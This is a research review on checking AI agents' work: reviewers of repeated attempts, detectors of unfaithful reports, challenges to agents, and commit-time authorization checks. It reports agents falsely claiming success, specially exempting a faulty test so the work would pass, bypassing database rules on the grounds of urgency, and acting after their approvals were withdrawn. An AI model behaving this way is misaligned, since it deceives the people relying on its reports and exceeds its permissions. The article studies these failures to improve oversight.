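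The system divides the review accordingly. One reviewer looks for evidence to settle the disagreements between attempts. Another, in a separate context, looks for reasons why the shared answers might be wrong. In the paper's example, the task is to find a company's revenue, and two attempts give 100 million dollars while a third gives 120 million. The first reviewer finds that the lower figure comes from a draft that the final report replaced. The second checks the currency, which all three attempts agree on, and finds that it should be euros. In a third context, the system then combines the findings, picks the best attempt and corrects it to 120 million euros.

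Across five benchmarks of office and coding work, the system's results scored an average of 6.4 points higher than single attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.2 points higher than those by Gemini 3.5 Flash. Picking the best of ten attempts without correcting it gained 4.1 points for Opus and 4.4 for Gemini, while majority voting over the same attempts gained less than one point. A reviewer with the same files and tools, but without the two-part procedure or written guidance on common mistakes, gained about two points when it only picked an attempt. Access to the evidence therefore explains part of the benefit, and knowing what to look for explains much of the rest.

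Errors shared by every attempt remain the weak point of separate review. In about 70 per cent of the cases where the second reviewer wrongly approved an answer common to all ten attempts, it had checked a correct intermediate result and missed a mistake in a later step. When Zhang, Han and colleagues let the model improve its own checking guidance by studying past failures, it added a warning not to treat getting the same result on recalculation as confirmation.

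Producing the attempts accounts for most of the expense. The roughly 26,000 attempts in the study cost over 100,000 dollars, or about 40 dollars for every ten. With Claude Opus 4.8, reviewing the attempts and picking one costs about four dollars per task, and correcting it as well costs about three times as much. Zhang, Han and colleagues compare their system with other ways of using the same ten attempts, which is a fair test of the review but doesn't show whether a developer with 40 dollars to spend should buy ten attempts or one attempt with much more checking along the way.

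Reviewing finished attempts also doesn't prevent a bad action during any of them. An agent can draft a report ten times without harm, but if it attempts to pay a supplier ten times, it could make ten payments unless the harness holds every payment until the review is over.

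## Does the final report match the work, and does questioning the agent help?

An agent usually ends a run by reporting what it did. The report can misdescribe sound work or present failed work as successful. Many developers read only the report, and later agents may rely on it to continue the job, so both the report and the work need checking.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found both kinds of error in *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. One agent created four to-do files and reported that the number of open tasks had risen from 6 to 14. The files were fine, but the correct total was 10. Another agent had to update a pull request (a proposal to merge code into a project). It merged the changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result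 to the wrong repository, so the pull request hadn't changed.

The researchers sampled 435 reports, one per session, and compared each with the record of the work before it. In 162 of them (37 per cent), at least one claim contradicted the record or went beyond it. A miscounted to-do list is enough to put a report in this group, so the percentage isn't a failure rate for the work.

In a separate set of 339 faulty claims, 69 per cent overstated what the work had achieved. These claims often had real evidence behind them. One agent got a plugin to start in a test with a stand-in for the real program and reported that it should now start normally, but the user's next attempt hung. Another agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had run on the previous version. A checker who only confirms that a test passed would accept both reports, so the checker also has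 to establish which version the test covered and under what conditions. All 339 claims come from cases where a user objected and the agent then admitted the error, so the set excludes errors that nobody noticed.

### How often do agents claim success after failing?

In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) ran an agent based on Qwen3.7-Plus on 361 desktop tasks. It fully solved 290. Of the 71 failures, 64 ended with a claim of success and none with an admission of failure, although the agent had a command for declaring it. The agent claimed success in 331 runs, and 80.7 per cent of those claims were true. Since it solved 80.3 per cent of all the tasks, a claim of success gave a user almost no information about whether it had solved a particular task.

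The agent was sometimes more candid in its reasoning during the work than in its final report. In one failed run it wrote, "At this point, I should declare the task as infeasible," and then reported the task as done.

Admissions of failure seem to be much more reliable than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) had coding agents build and improve other agents, and compared their final reports with the records. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a checker with limited time should concentrate on claims of success.

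Published rates of false reporting differ enormously, mostly because they count different things:

- Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's own tests, gives the share of dishonest summaries after failed coding sessions as 65.2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 4.6 per cent for the newer Claude Fable 5.
- An analysis of 8,600 real sessions, *measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2 per cent of them.
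- *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, puts dishonest behaviour during internal use below 0.0002 per cent. One example is an agent that faked a trial run while actually posting to GitHub.

The first figure covers only failed sessions, and the last apparently covers every response, however trivial. For someone deciding whether to check a report, the most useful figure is the share of success claims that are false, which was 19 per cent in the desktop tasks.

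How often agents falsely claim success also varies with the setting. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, analysed customer-service runs by eight families of models. Among failed runs, 45 per cent in the airline tasks and 47 per cent in the retail tasks ended with a false claim of success, compared with 3 per cent in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state of the system independently. Advani suggests that this kept false claims down, but only the telecom tasks allowed such checks, and they also differ from the others in other ways.

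Weak evidence suggests that inaccurate reporting by agents is becoming more prominent. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identified 16,118 episodes in which developers corrected coding agents or objected to their work. Inaccurate reporting occurred in 22.6 per cent of the episodes, and its share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, while episodes of all kinds became rarer per user message. The growth was not statistically significant within command-line tools or code editors taken separately, so it may partly reflect a shift from one to the other.

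### Checking claims against the record

Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, built a verifier called Sauron that checks both the final state of the environment and the trajectory. In their example, a user asks an agent to track February's spending and update a savings report, and the agent replies that it has. The report lists total Amazon spending as $1,147, but the account data the agent retrieved shows $1,832.48.

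Sauron starts from a list of requirements, such as "the saved Amazon total matches the retrieved account data". A model called the investigator searches the files and the trajectory with small queries and proposes findings, each with a reference to its source. A separate step then fetches the source and tests the finding. Ordinary code compares exact values, and a model given only the finding and the cited passage judges anything that needs interpretation. Sauron accepts a verdict only if findings that passed this test support it.

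To test the verifier, the researchers made 637 pairs of records, each with a faulty version and a clean one, covering 13 kinds of fault. For one kind, they added a claim to the agent's final response about an action the agent never took. They also added a claim to the clean version, but about an action in the trajectory, so a verifier couldn't do well by rejecting every added sentence. Other faults included a missing tool call and a write that changed nothing. All the verifiers used GPT-5.6 Sol.

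| Verifier | Evidence available besides the final response | Faulty records caught | Clean records flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | Final state and trajectory | 97% | 2% |
| Autorubric, with trajectory added | Trajectory | 84% | 13% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Final state and trajectory | 78% | 42% |
| Gandalf, with trajectory added | Final state and trajectory | 74% | 7% |
| Gandalf | Final state | 52% | 43% |
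| Autorubric | None | 51% | 68% |

Autorubric flagged clean records more often than faulty ones when it saw only the agent's response. Adding the trajectory helped a lot, but verifiers that had the evidence did not always compare the right parts of it. When the agent's claims disagreed with the final state, Gandalf still flagged more clean records than faulty ones, even though it had access to both.

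In a separate test, Sauron agreed less with human graders when it lost access to the trajectory. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed faults and false alarms, fell from 0.96 to 0.81. Removing the step that tests each finding lowered the score by only 0.03, so most of the benefit came from access to the trajectory and a smaller part from testing the findings.

The researchers designed the faults themselves, and real ones are harder to find. Sauron located 73 per cent of the errors that human annotators had marked in real trajectories from a set of assistant tasks, and 43 per cent of those in software repairs. Sauron also needs someone to write the requirements first. Checking a run cost about three dollars, with an average of 26 requirements per run.

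Yang and colleagues' detector, FaithDetector, starts from the claims in the report instead, so it needs no such list. It uses GPT-6 Astra and looks for the kinds of error the researchers had found in other reports. It caught 87 per cent of the unfaithful claims, and 91 per cent of its alarms were correct. When the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra the same records and simply asked it to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60 per cent, and 79 per cent of its alarms were correct. The researchers acknowledge that the human labels and the detector may share some errors, but the gap suggests that a checker does better when told what to look for.

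Having a model read the conversation is a poor substitute for checking the result. Advani tried five models as judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, with several sets of instructions. None scored above 0.65 at telling false success from real success, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A confident closing message made them more likely to accept the work, whether or not the agent had succeeded.

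### Asking the agent what it left out

Checking the claims in a report can't reveal a shortcut that the report omits. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave Claude models programming tasks in which a test contradicted the instructions, so no honest solution could pass. In 55 runs the agent passed anyway by writing code that made an exception for the faulty test. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 never mentioned the exception while working in their 52 runs, mostly because they wrote no text for the user. When Ghosh then asked for a final report on what the agent had changed, why, and anything the user should know, all 55 reports named the exception.

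A judge that read only these reports identified all 55 cases, whereas Advani's judges read far more text and did badly. The first judge did better because Ghosh's agents had described their shortcuts honestly.

Questioning an agent probably works best when the answer is already in its record. An agent that has just written an exception for one test can describe it. The agent that uploaded its work to the wrong repository did not know about the mistake, and would probably have written "Done" again. Developers also cannot rely on agents to answer honestly, since agents in the failed coding runs described earlier often fabricated success once they were stuck.

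### What a challenge can add

A user's question can prompt the agent to run a new search or recheck the record, and it can supply evidence the agent never had. In the to-do example, the user asked why the number of open tasks had jumped, and the agent recounted the files and found ten. In the pull-request example, the user pointed out that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent checked where the pull request pointed, realized that it had used the wrong repository, and sent the work to the right one.

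Such exchanges took a median of three user messages and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time, excluding the user's time between messages. The averages were 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes. Because Yang and colleagues selected cases where the agent admitted the problem, their study can't be used to estimate how often a challenge succeeds. Tang and colleagues found that 91 per cent of visible resolutions followed an objection and 3 per cent came from the agent alone, but they counted only problems that a developer had objected to, which biases the results towards the first figure.

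Correcting an answer doesn't correct everything that already depends on it. The wrong to-do count was also in a project file, so the agent had to change the file and get the change merged. If an agent has sent a payment to the wrong person, questioning it may lead it to admit the mistake, but the admission doesn't recover the money.

### "Are you sure?"

A challenge can also make an agent abandon a correct answer. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) measured both effects in small models on multiple-choice questions. After each answer, the user wrote, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model could then write a reply before choosing again. A short reply had at most 96 tokens (pieces of words), and a long one at most 1,024.

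| Model, questions and reply | Right at first | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge, short | 65.8% | 12.3% | 8.4% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge, long | 66.0% | 43.2% | 13.6% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, general knowledge, short | 70.2% | 21.8% | 13.0% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, general knowledge, long | 70.5% | 43.1% | 12.6% | +3.8 |
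| Qwen3-4B, science, long | 85.9% | 49.6% | 3.6% | +3.9 |
| OLMo-2-7B, science, long | 76.6% | 36.8% | 12.8% | −1.2 |

Room to reason mainly helped the models correct wrong answers. If a model is right at first with probability $a$, corrects a share $c$ of its wrong answers and abandons a share $k$ of its right ones, its accuracy changes by

$$(1-a)c - ak$$

The challenge therefore helps only if $a$ is below $c/(c+k)$. For Qwen3-4B on general knowledge with long replies, this break-even point is 76 per cent. Suppose an agent with the same rates of correction and abandonment wrote 1,000 reports, of which 950 were right. Challenging all of them would correct about 22 wrong reports and spoil about 129 right ones. A more accurate agent would probably abandon fewer right answers, but even with the much better rates on science questions, the break-even point is 93 per cent, still below this agent's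 95 per cent accuracy. It makes more sense to challenge only the reports that look doubtful.

Multiple-choice questions also make corrections easier. A model that drops a wrong answer and guesses among the other three options is right a third of the time, but an agent questioned about its work report has no such list to guess from. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir (2026) used open trivia questions and found the opposite balance. Two very small models switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 42 and 43 per cent of cases, and corrected only about 13 per cent of their wrong answers.

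A concession does not reliably show that a model has changed its answer. On general-knowledge questions with long replies, OLMo-2-7B opened 80 per cent of its replies with a phrase such as "You're right", but abandoned only 20 per cent of its correct answers.

### Bare doubt, evidence and a request to rerun

*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) distinguishes six kinds of challenge, including correcting a fact, questioning the source and doubting the model's competence. In the fuel-cost example, the finance manager could ask whether the agent is sure, mention that the summer's invoices went up, or tell it to reopen the spreadsheet and quote the column heading above 1.48. The agent can answer the first question from its own notes, but quoting the heading would reveal that 1.48 came from the budget column.

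Models are more likely to change their answers when a challenge includes a claim, even a false one. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" changed 4 to 11 per cent of answers, depending on the model, while a false counter-claim changed 15 to 34 per cent. A mistaken user can therefore talk an agent out of a correct result, so users should point to a source that the agent can open.

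Small changes in wording also affect how models respond. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) compared phrasings of the same objection. With one phrasing, models dropped their answer without giving another in 0.9 per cent of cases. With three others, which did not explicitly ask the model to reconsider or double-check, the rate was 25 to 30 per cent. Many of these replies disputed the user's framing without reconsidering the question.

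None of these conversations resembles a long run in which an agent can repeat its tests. The comparison of 17 checking designs described earlier comes closer, because its agent had tools. Its rejection message in effect challenged the agent's work without naming any defects. On Terminal-Bench, this generally helped less than a critic's list of specific defects, but that wasn't the case on SWE-bench Verified. The critic had also found the defects for the agent, so the wording alone doesn't explain the gap on Terminal-Bench.

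### Training agents to report their own failures

Tang and colleagues suggest that current training rewards working code and claims of completion more than honest reporting, which is harder to measure. Yang and colleagues propose scoring the report separately from the task. A grader would compare an accurate report of the same work with one that overstates the result and one that hedges everything. All three would get the same credit for the task, but only the accurate report would get full credit for reporting. The hedged report is included because an agent could otherwise avoid false claims by claiming nothing.

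Nobody has tested this design, and it could backfire. If the detector that assigns the reward makes mistakes, agents may learn to write reports that get past it. Yang and colleagues cite a model that was trained to simulate an agent's environment and learned to add assurances of success to its predictions. This raised its scores from a model judge without making the predictions more accurate. The drop from 65.2 to 4.6 per cent between two Claude models shows that reporting can improve a lot, but not what caused the improvement.

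### An agent that could name the rule it had broken

*The Feature That Has Never Worked* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes 64 incidents from building a live-music app with Claude Code. In 31 of them, the agent released work without testing it. In 19, it broke a rule it knew. Some incidents fall into more than one category.

One evening in April, a concert had started but the app still listed it as "scheduled". Meiklejohn reported this to the agent as urgent. The agent fetched the password for the live database and changed the concert's status directly, although its instructions required every database change to go through a migration, a script that developers can review and test. When Meiklejohn asked why, the agent cited the rule and said it had put urgency first. The edit also removed the only live case that could have shown whether the underlying repair worked.

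The agent's ability to explain the rule in its admission doesn't show that it would have obeyed if reminded in time. When it was questioned, the conversation already contained the action, the rule and an objection linking the two, so the agent only had to match them. Before acting, it had to notice without help that one instruction among many applied, while an urgent request conflicted with that instruction. Ghosh's agents likewise described their exceptions accurately in all 55 reports, but only after writing those exceptions. The coding agent that deleted the database of the software company PocketOS also described what it had done accurately, and apologised, after the deletion.

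The agent's explanation is also weak evidence of why it acted as it did. The agent gave it in answer to a question, after the user had stressed the urgency, and a model can produce a plausible reason that didn't drive the action. A proper test would send the same request with and without the urgent wording, and ask the agent about the rule beforehand in half of the runs.

The log can't settle this, because it covers one developer, one project and mostly one agent. It also contains only failures, so it doesn't show how often the agent remembered a rule and obeyed it. The agent logged the incidents itself, at Meiklejohn's request.

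When Meiklejohn asked for a safeguard against one kind of mistake, the agent wrote a promise to verify its queries in future. Meiklejohn logged the promise as a further incident and now accepts only safeguards that run as code, such as a hook that blocks direct writes to the database. The hook runs before the write, whether or not the agent remembers the rule. Meiklejohn reports that some kinds of incident have since become rarer, but gives no rates.

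## What must be checked when an action takes effect?

A check at commit has to establish whether an earlier approval still covers the action the agent is about to take. Suppose the bus company's finance manager approves a 40,000 euro payment to a fuel supplier at ten in the morning, and the agent makes the payment at three. By then the supplier may have corrected the invoice to 36,000 euros, or the manager may have withdrawn the approval after a phone call. The agent may also be about to pay into a different account from the one the manager saw, in which case the approval never covered the payment. The manager could not have seen any of these problems at ten, however carefully they read the request.

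### The gap between check and use

A time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) error occurs when a condition changes after a program checks it but before the program acts on it. In a classic security example, a program with administrator rights checks that a user may open a file, but an attacker makes the file's name point to a different file just before the program opens it. Agents widen this gap because the model spends seconds reasoning between reading and acting, and a person may take hours to approve the action.

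*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) introduces TOCTOU-Bench, a test set for this problem with 66 tasks in simulated banking, travel and office environments. In 56 of them, a later tool call relies on data read by an earlier call, so a change in between could make the action wrong. With GPT-4o as the agent, rewriting the user's request to discourage such plans only reduced their number from 55 to 53. A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tools found 14 per cent of the vulnerable cases in the agent's own plans. Fusing two tools into one, so that the second runs straight after the first, cut the average gap between them from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

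With all three measures together, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12 to 8 per cent, a difference of about three runs in 66. The study counted opportunities for a harmful change, not actual harm. Fusing tools removes the step in which the model reads the first result, so it can't help an agent that needs that result to decide what to do.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, changed web pages while agents were planning. In one task, the agent had to buy a ticket if it cost no more than $600, and the price rose from $500 to $700 after the agent had read it. All ten open-source browser agents tested failed on at least one of three kinds of change: page layout, data such as prices, and codes that expire. Agents that select a button by its identity often withstood layout changes better than agents that click at a screen position, but this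 didn't help when only the price changed. The researchers' remedy watches the page while the agent plans and cancels the click if anything relevant has changed. This shortens the time in which a change can go unnoticed from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second, but doesn't eliminate it.

Approvals also go out of date without an attacker. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, studied five simulated self-adjusting systems, such as a sensor network that may lose at most 10 per cent of its data packets. Of the approvals that were right when given, between 3.4 and 24.7 per cent were wrong eight steps later, depending on the system. The researchers then gave each approval a lifetime equal to the distance to the limit divided by the recent speed of change. If packet loss is 6 per cent and has been moving by about one point per step, the approval lasts four steps. Rejecting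 approvals past their lifetime reduced the share of wrong ones to between 0 and 1.8 per cent. The estimate fails if the value suddenly jumps, so it is mainly useful where the system can't read the current value just before it acts.

### A rule for authority at commit

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes a rule called commit-time authorization. An action may take effect only if at least one complete, current justification covers exactly that action at that moment. A justification has up to five parts:

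| Part | In the payment example |
|---|---|
| Live grant | The manager approved the payment and hasn't withdrawn the approval |
| Current premises | The invoice is still the version that the manager saw |
| Completed dependencies | The warehouse has confirmed the delivery |
| Binding to the exact action | Amount, account and reference match the approval |
| Eligible path | Nobody has cancelled or replaced the run that is making the payment |

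All the parts checked must belong to the same justification. Suppose the manager approves version 7 of an invoice. The supplier then issues version 8, and the manager approves it but later withdraws that approval. The approval of version 7 is still live and version 8 is the current invoice, so a program that checks separately for a live approval and a current invoice will make the payment, even though no live approval covers version 8. If one approval lapses but another complete one remains, the payment can go ahead.

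The service that makes the change has to run the test and the change as one indivisible step. This is harder when one service stores the approvals and another makes the payments. The approval service can then issue a single-use, short-lived permit for the exact action, and the payment service uses up the permit as it pays. If the manager withdraws the approval while a permit is outstanding, the payment can still go through until the permit expires. In tests, the complete procedure took about 47 to 57 milliseconds, which is negligible in a run that lasts hours.

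### Seventeen approvals that covered the wrong thing

To show that the problem occurs in practice, Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories about agent products, all of which the vendors have fixed. Thirteen concern the agent OpenClaw, two the code editor Cursor and two Claude Code. These are five of them:

| What the user approved | What the product could run | Had anything changed in between? |
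|---|---|---|
| A command as displayed | The command with arguments that the display left out | No |
| A command in one folder | The same command in another folder | No |
| A plugin at one fixed version | The newest version on a branch with the same name | No |
| The command `sh ./script.sh` | The script after someone had rewritten it | Yes |
| A working folder | A different folder, after someone had redirected a link | Yes |

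In 12 of the 17 cases, the product did something the approval didn't cover, so the flaw didn't depend on anything changing between approval and action. In the other five, an approval remained in force after the facts behind it had changed. A check that only confirms that nothing has changed would therefore have missed most of these flaws. The check also has to compare the action with what the approver saw. Because one product accounts for most of the cases, the 12-to-5 split shouldn't be read as a general rate.

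An action can also take effect before its check is complete. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, describes a flaw, since patched, that allowed early versions of Claude Code to run code from an untrusted project before the user had said whether to trust it.

Shu (2026), in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, measured the effect of commit checks that cover only part of the rule. A program changed the action, the authority or the surrounding conditions after approval, which made 4,403 actions invalid and left 5,899 valid. Checking only at approval let through every invalid action because all the changes came later. At commit, checking the action alone let through 60.5 per cent of the invalid actions, and checking only the authority and conditions let through 39.0 per cent. Checking all three together let through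 none. Every version of the check allowed all the valid actions.

### Do agents notice that they have lost permission?

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents would stop on their own. Five models worked on 18 service tasks. Their instructions permitted a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, either the approval's owner withdrew it or one of the conditions changed. The agent either received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool to look up the current status. The table shows the number of runs in which the agent completed the task with an unauthorised change.

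| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because its provider refused some of the requests. The first column overstates the agents' carelessness, since without a signal they could not discover a withdrawn approval. But in 14 of the 36 cases their ordinary tools would have revealed the change, and GPT still went ahead in eight of those and Sonnet in nine.

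A notice almost solved the problem for the three strongest models. The status tool helped only models that used it, and GPT consulted it after the change in 34 of 36 runs and Sonnet in 12. But an agent that checks can still lose its permission just after its last check, and some frameworks give it no chance to check. LangChain's approval feature shows the model the current state when the model requests a change, waits for a person's approval, and then runs the call without rechecking. In 23 runs where the facts changed during the wait, it carried out all 28 pending changes without authority.

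Tests of the work don't reveal a missing permission either. In another experiment, coding agents fixed a bug, tested the fix and published it, but the owner withdrew permission to publish to the live system partway through. A service that checked only the state of the code accepted all 12 publications by GPT, Fable and Sonnet, and every one passed its tests. A service that also checked the permission accepted none, as follows from its design. In 11 of those 12 runs, the agents then published to a test system instead, for which they had separate permission.

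Benchmarks can reward the same violation. Santos-Grueiro added a permission to three customer-service tasks and withdrew it just before the first change. Four of the five models still completed every such run, and the benchmark's official scoring gave those runs full marks because it depends only on the final database.

### Read, validate, write

Databases faced a similar problem long before agents did, because many programs may try to change the same record at once. One solution is locking, where a program reserves the record and everyone else waits until it has finished. This is fine for a few milliseconds, but if an agent locked a customer's record for a three-hour run, the company's staff couldn't update the customer's address until the run ended.

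The other solution, called optimistic concurrency control, assumes that conflicts are rare and looks for them at the end. It has three phases:

1. **Read.** The program reads what it needs and prepares its changes in a private copy.
2. **Validate.** When it is ready to commit, the database checks whether anyone has changed the data that the program relied on.
3. **Write.** If validation succeeds, the changes take effect. Otherwise, the database discards them and the program has to start again from the current data.

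The pattern suits agents because they spend most of a long run reading and thinking, and other people can keep working during that time. *TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to save time. It predicts a coding agent's next tool calls and runs them early in isolated copies, then commits each result only after validating it against the committed state. Agents finished 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified 1.31 times as fast, and an audit of 4,010 validations found none that had wrongly accepted a result.

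The second and third phases must form one step so that nothing can change between them. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured how much this matters in a PostgreSQL database. When they forced a change between a separate check and the write, 45.5 per cent of all writes were unsafe, the same as with no check. When other programs made changes at random times, at most 0.2 per cent of attempts resulted in unsafe writes with the separate check, compared with up to 66.0 per cent without it. Checking late therefore prevents nearly all accidental conflicts, and joining the check to the write prevents the rest, including those that an attacker has timed to fall between the two.

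### Has anything changed, or has anything important changed?

Validation can compare versions or conditions. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, an agent wants to promote a snapshot, which means making a stored copy of some data the official one. It reads that the snapshot is at version 17, has passed its quality tests and isn't yet promoted. Then something changes:

| Change before the promotion | Version check | Condition check |
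|---|---|---|
| The snapshot fails a quality test and moves to version 18 | Blocks | Blocks |
| An audit entry moves it to version 18 | Blocks | Allows |
| A monitoring note appears elsewhere and the version stays at 17 | Allows | Allows |

The version check blocks the promotion after the audit entry, even though the promotion is still safe. The condition check is unaffected by the entry because it tests only the facts that make promotion acceptable.

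The researchers tried both checks on 16 kinds of operation, including deleting files, restarting jobs and granting access. The third column of the next table covers the 1,600 harmless changes, and the other two cover all 3,520 attempts for each kind of check.

| Check | Unsafe writes | Safe actions blocked after a harmless change | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
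| Condition, tested separately before the write | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Version of the whole database, as part of the write | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Version of the record, as part of the write | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Condition, as part of the write | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

Safe completions include some cases where another program had already produced the right result. The 80 per cent figure depends on the experiment's design, because four fifths of the harmless changes touched the record and so raised its version number. In a real system it could be far lower or nearly as high, depending on how often people make unimportant edits to the records that agents use. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) reports a milder version of the same trade-off. With 20 per cent of inputs changing, 80.1 per cent of transactions could commit if the system cancelled them whenever an input changed, and 92.8 per cent could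 commit if it rechecked the conditions instead.

A condition check can catch only the problems its conditions cover. Zheng and colleagues also tested five hazards that their conditions didn't mention, such as an expired approval or a new job that had started using a file the agent was about to delete. The condition check missed all five in every trial. The record's version check caught three of them, because those hazards changed the record itself. It missed the other two, which showed up only in other tables. A version check therefore gives crude protection against problems that nobody anticipated. For a rare action that would do great harm if wrong, it seems worth accepting the version check's needless blocks and having someone look again. For frequent actions with well-understood conditions, the condition check wastes much less work.

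Adding a test to the check is not enough when a condition depends on other records. The researchers added a test for jobs using the file, and it caught jobs that had registered earlier but missed every job that was registering at that moment. They solved this by making both programs reserve the file's record first, which works only if the developer controls both programs.

The harness, not the model, should record the version number. When the database relied on the number the model wrote in its request, 4.9 per cent of decisions led to an unsafe write; when it used the number from the harness's record, none did. One small model, Phi-4-mini, wrote a different number from the one it had seen in 43.7 per cent of its requests. If a model that saw an earlier version writes 18 by mistake, and a failed test has just moved the snapshot to version 18, the numbers match and the promotion goes through.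 The models in this comparison were small, and larger ones probably copy numbers more reliably, but there is little reason to depend on that.

An agent's own actions can also make an approval out of date. In the LangChain experiment, all five models grouped two approved changes to the same ticket into one message. The first change gave the ticket a new version number, but the approval for the second applied only to the old version. Whether the second change should still go through depends on whether the two changes affect each other, which a version number can't show.

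### Cordon holds back effects until the task is finished

The checks so far examine one action at a time, but several harmless actions can add up to a harmful one. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent investigating an outage. The agent reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log, writes a note about the repair, and prepares a message to the team's chat channel. Reading logs and messaging the team are both part of its job, but the key may pass through the summary into the message.

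Cordon treats the whole task as one transaction. When the agent edits or deletes a file, Cordon makes the change in a separate copy that only the agent can see. It holds messages and other outside actions in an outbox. It also records which earlier results each result came from, so it can trace the chat message back to the log with the key. At the end, Cordon checks the files, the outbox, the permissions and the links between results together. If everything is acceptable, it copies the changes into the real workspace and sends the messages; otherwise, it discards both.

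Staging also lets a checker examine what a command did instead of what it looked like. In one test, a routine helper command added a line to a file that controls remote access to the computer. Nothing in the command revealed this, but the staged copy contained the changed file. The same approach could help people decide whether to approve commands such as `python3 setup.py`.

The researchers tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each led to a forbidden effect. Without protection, the agent carried out all 45. Existing types of defence, such as sandboxes and output filters, stopped 14 in time and detected another five afterwards. Cordon stopped all 45. The comparison favours Cordon because its developers wrote the workflows around the kinds of violation it checks for. Each workflow was also tested against only one of the existing defences, and a combination might have stopped more. On ordinary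 tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it. Tasks in which someone had to approve each risky step took 31 seconds on average instead of 26, including the wait for approval.

### Guarded Commits ties an approval to one exact action

When a person approves a merge in a separate window, the agent's harness may keep only a log entry saying so. In *Guarded Commits*, Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) point out that "Alice approved" doesn't identify which code Alice saw or which rules applied. In their design, the approval is a record that a program can check just before the action. The record contains a fingerprint of the approved code (a short value calculated from its entire content), the evidence on the reviewer's screen, and the version of the company's policy.

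Only one small program, the adapter, has the credential for merging. It merges the code if four conditions hold:

- The run went through the approval step that the plan requires for this path.
- The reviewer decided under the policy version and records that the system fixed at the start of the transaction.
- The code to be merged has the same fingerprint as the approved code. If the reviewer edited it, the fingerprint must match the edited version.
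- If the approval comes from an earlier decision or an automatic rule, the policy allows this and the circumstances match.

If the agent changes even one character after the review, the fingerprint no longer matches and the adapter blocks the merge. But an agent can bypass the adapter if it can get the merge credential another way, and coding agents often run commands with all of their user's credentials.

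The design also differs from commit-time authorization because its conditions refer to the policy and records as they stood at the start of the transaction. None of them tests whether the reviewer has since withdrawn a fresh approval. The design therefore provides strong evidence that this is the code Alice approved, but weaker evidence that she still approves. A developer who expects withdrawals would need to add a check of the current approval.

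Reusing earlier decisions could reduce the number of prompts, and so the tendency to approve them without reading. Bindschaedler and colleagues used 271,035 recorded reviews to estimate the effect of reusing a decision only when the recorded context was identical. This would have avoided 0.9 per cent of code reviews, 16.8 per cent of translation reviews and 72.0 per cent of reviews of writing suggestions. For the writing suggestions, however, about 38 per cent of the reused decisions differed from what the person decided the second time. An exact match therefore doesn't show that the reviewer would make the same decision again. The researchers haven't yet tested the design with a live agent.

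### What a commit check can't repair

An action can be authorised and still be wrong. In the fuel report, suppose the finance manager approves the exact text for publication. The approval is still valid, the text matches its fingerprint and nothing has changed since, so every authorisation check passes and the company publishes a fall in costs that never happened. To find the error, the checker would have to reopen the spreadsheet and know which cell the figure came from. If the agent's notes contain only "1.48" and someone has since replaced the spreadsheet, no check at commit can recover the missing column heading. The harness has to save the cell reference and column heading when the agent reads the figure.

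A commit check also can't enforce a condition that nobody wrote into it. Shu's check, which stopped all 4,403 invalid actions in the first experiment, let through 25 per cent of the attacks in a test suite by other researchers. Many of those attacks broke rules that the check didn't include, such as rules about where data came from. The system that came with the suite stopped every attack, so the information needed to stop them was available.

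Checking an agent's authority also doesn't stop it from paying the same invoice twice if the reply to its first payment request is lost. The approval may still be valid, and the second payment would match it exactly. The harness in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) therefore checks whether the first attempt succeeded before it retries.

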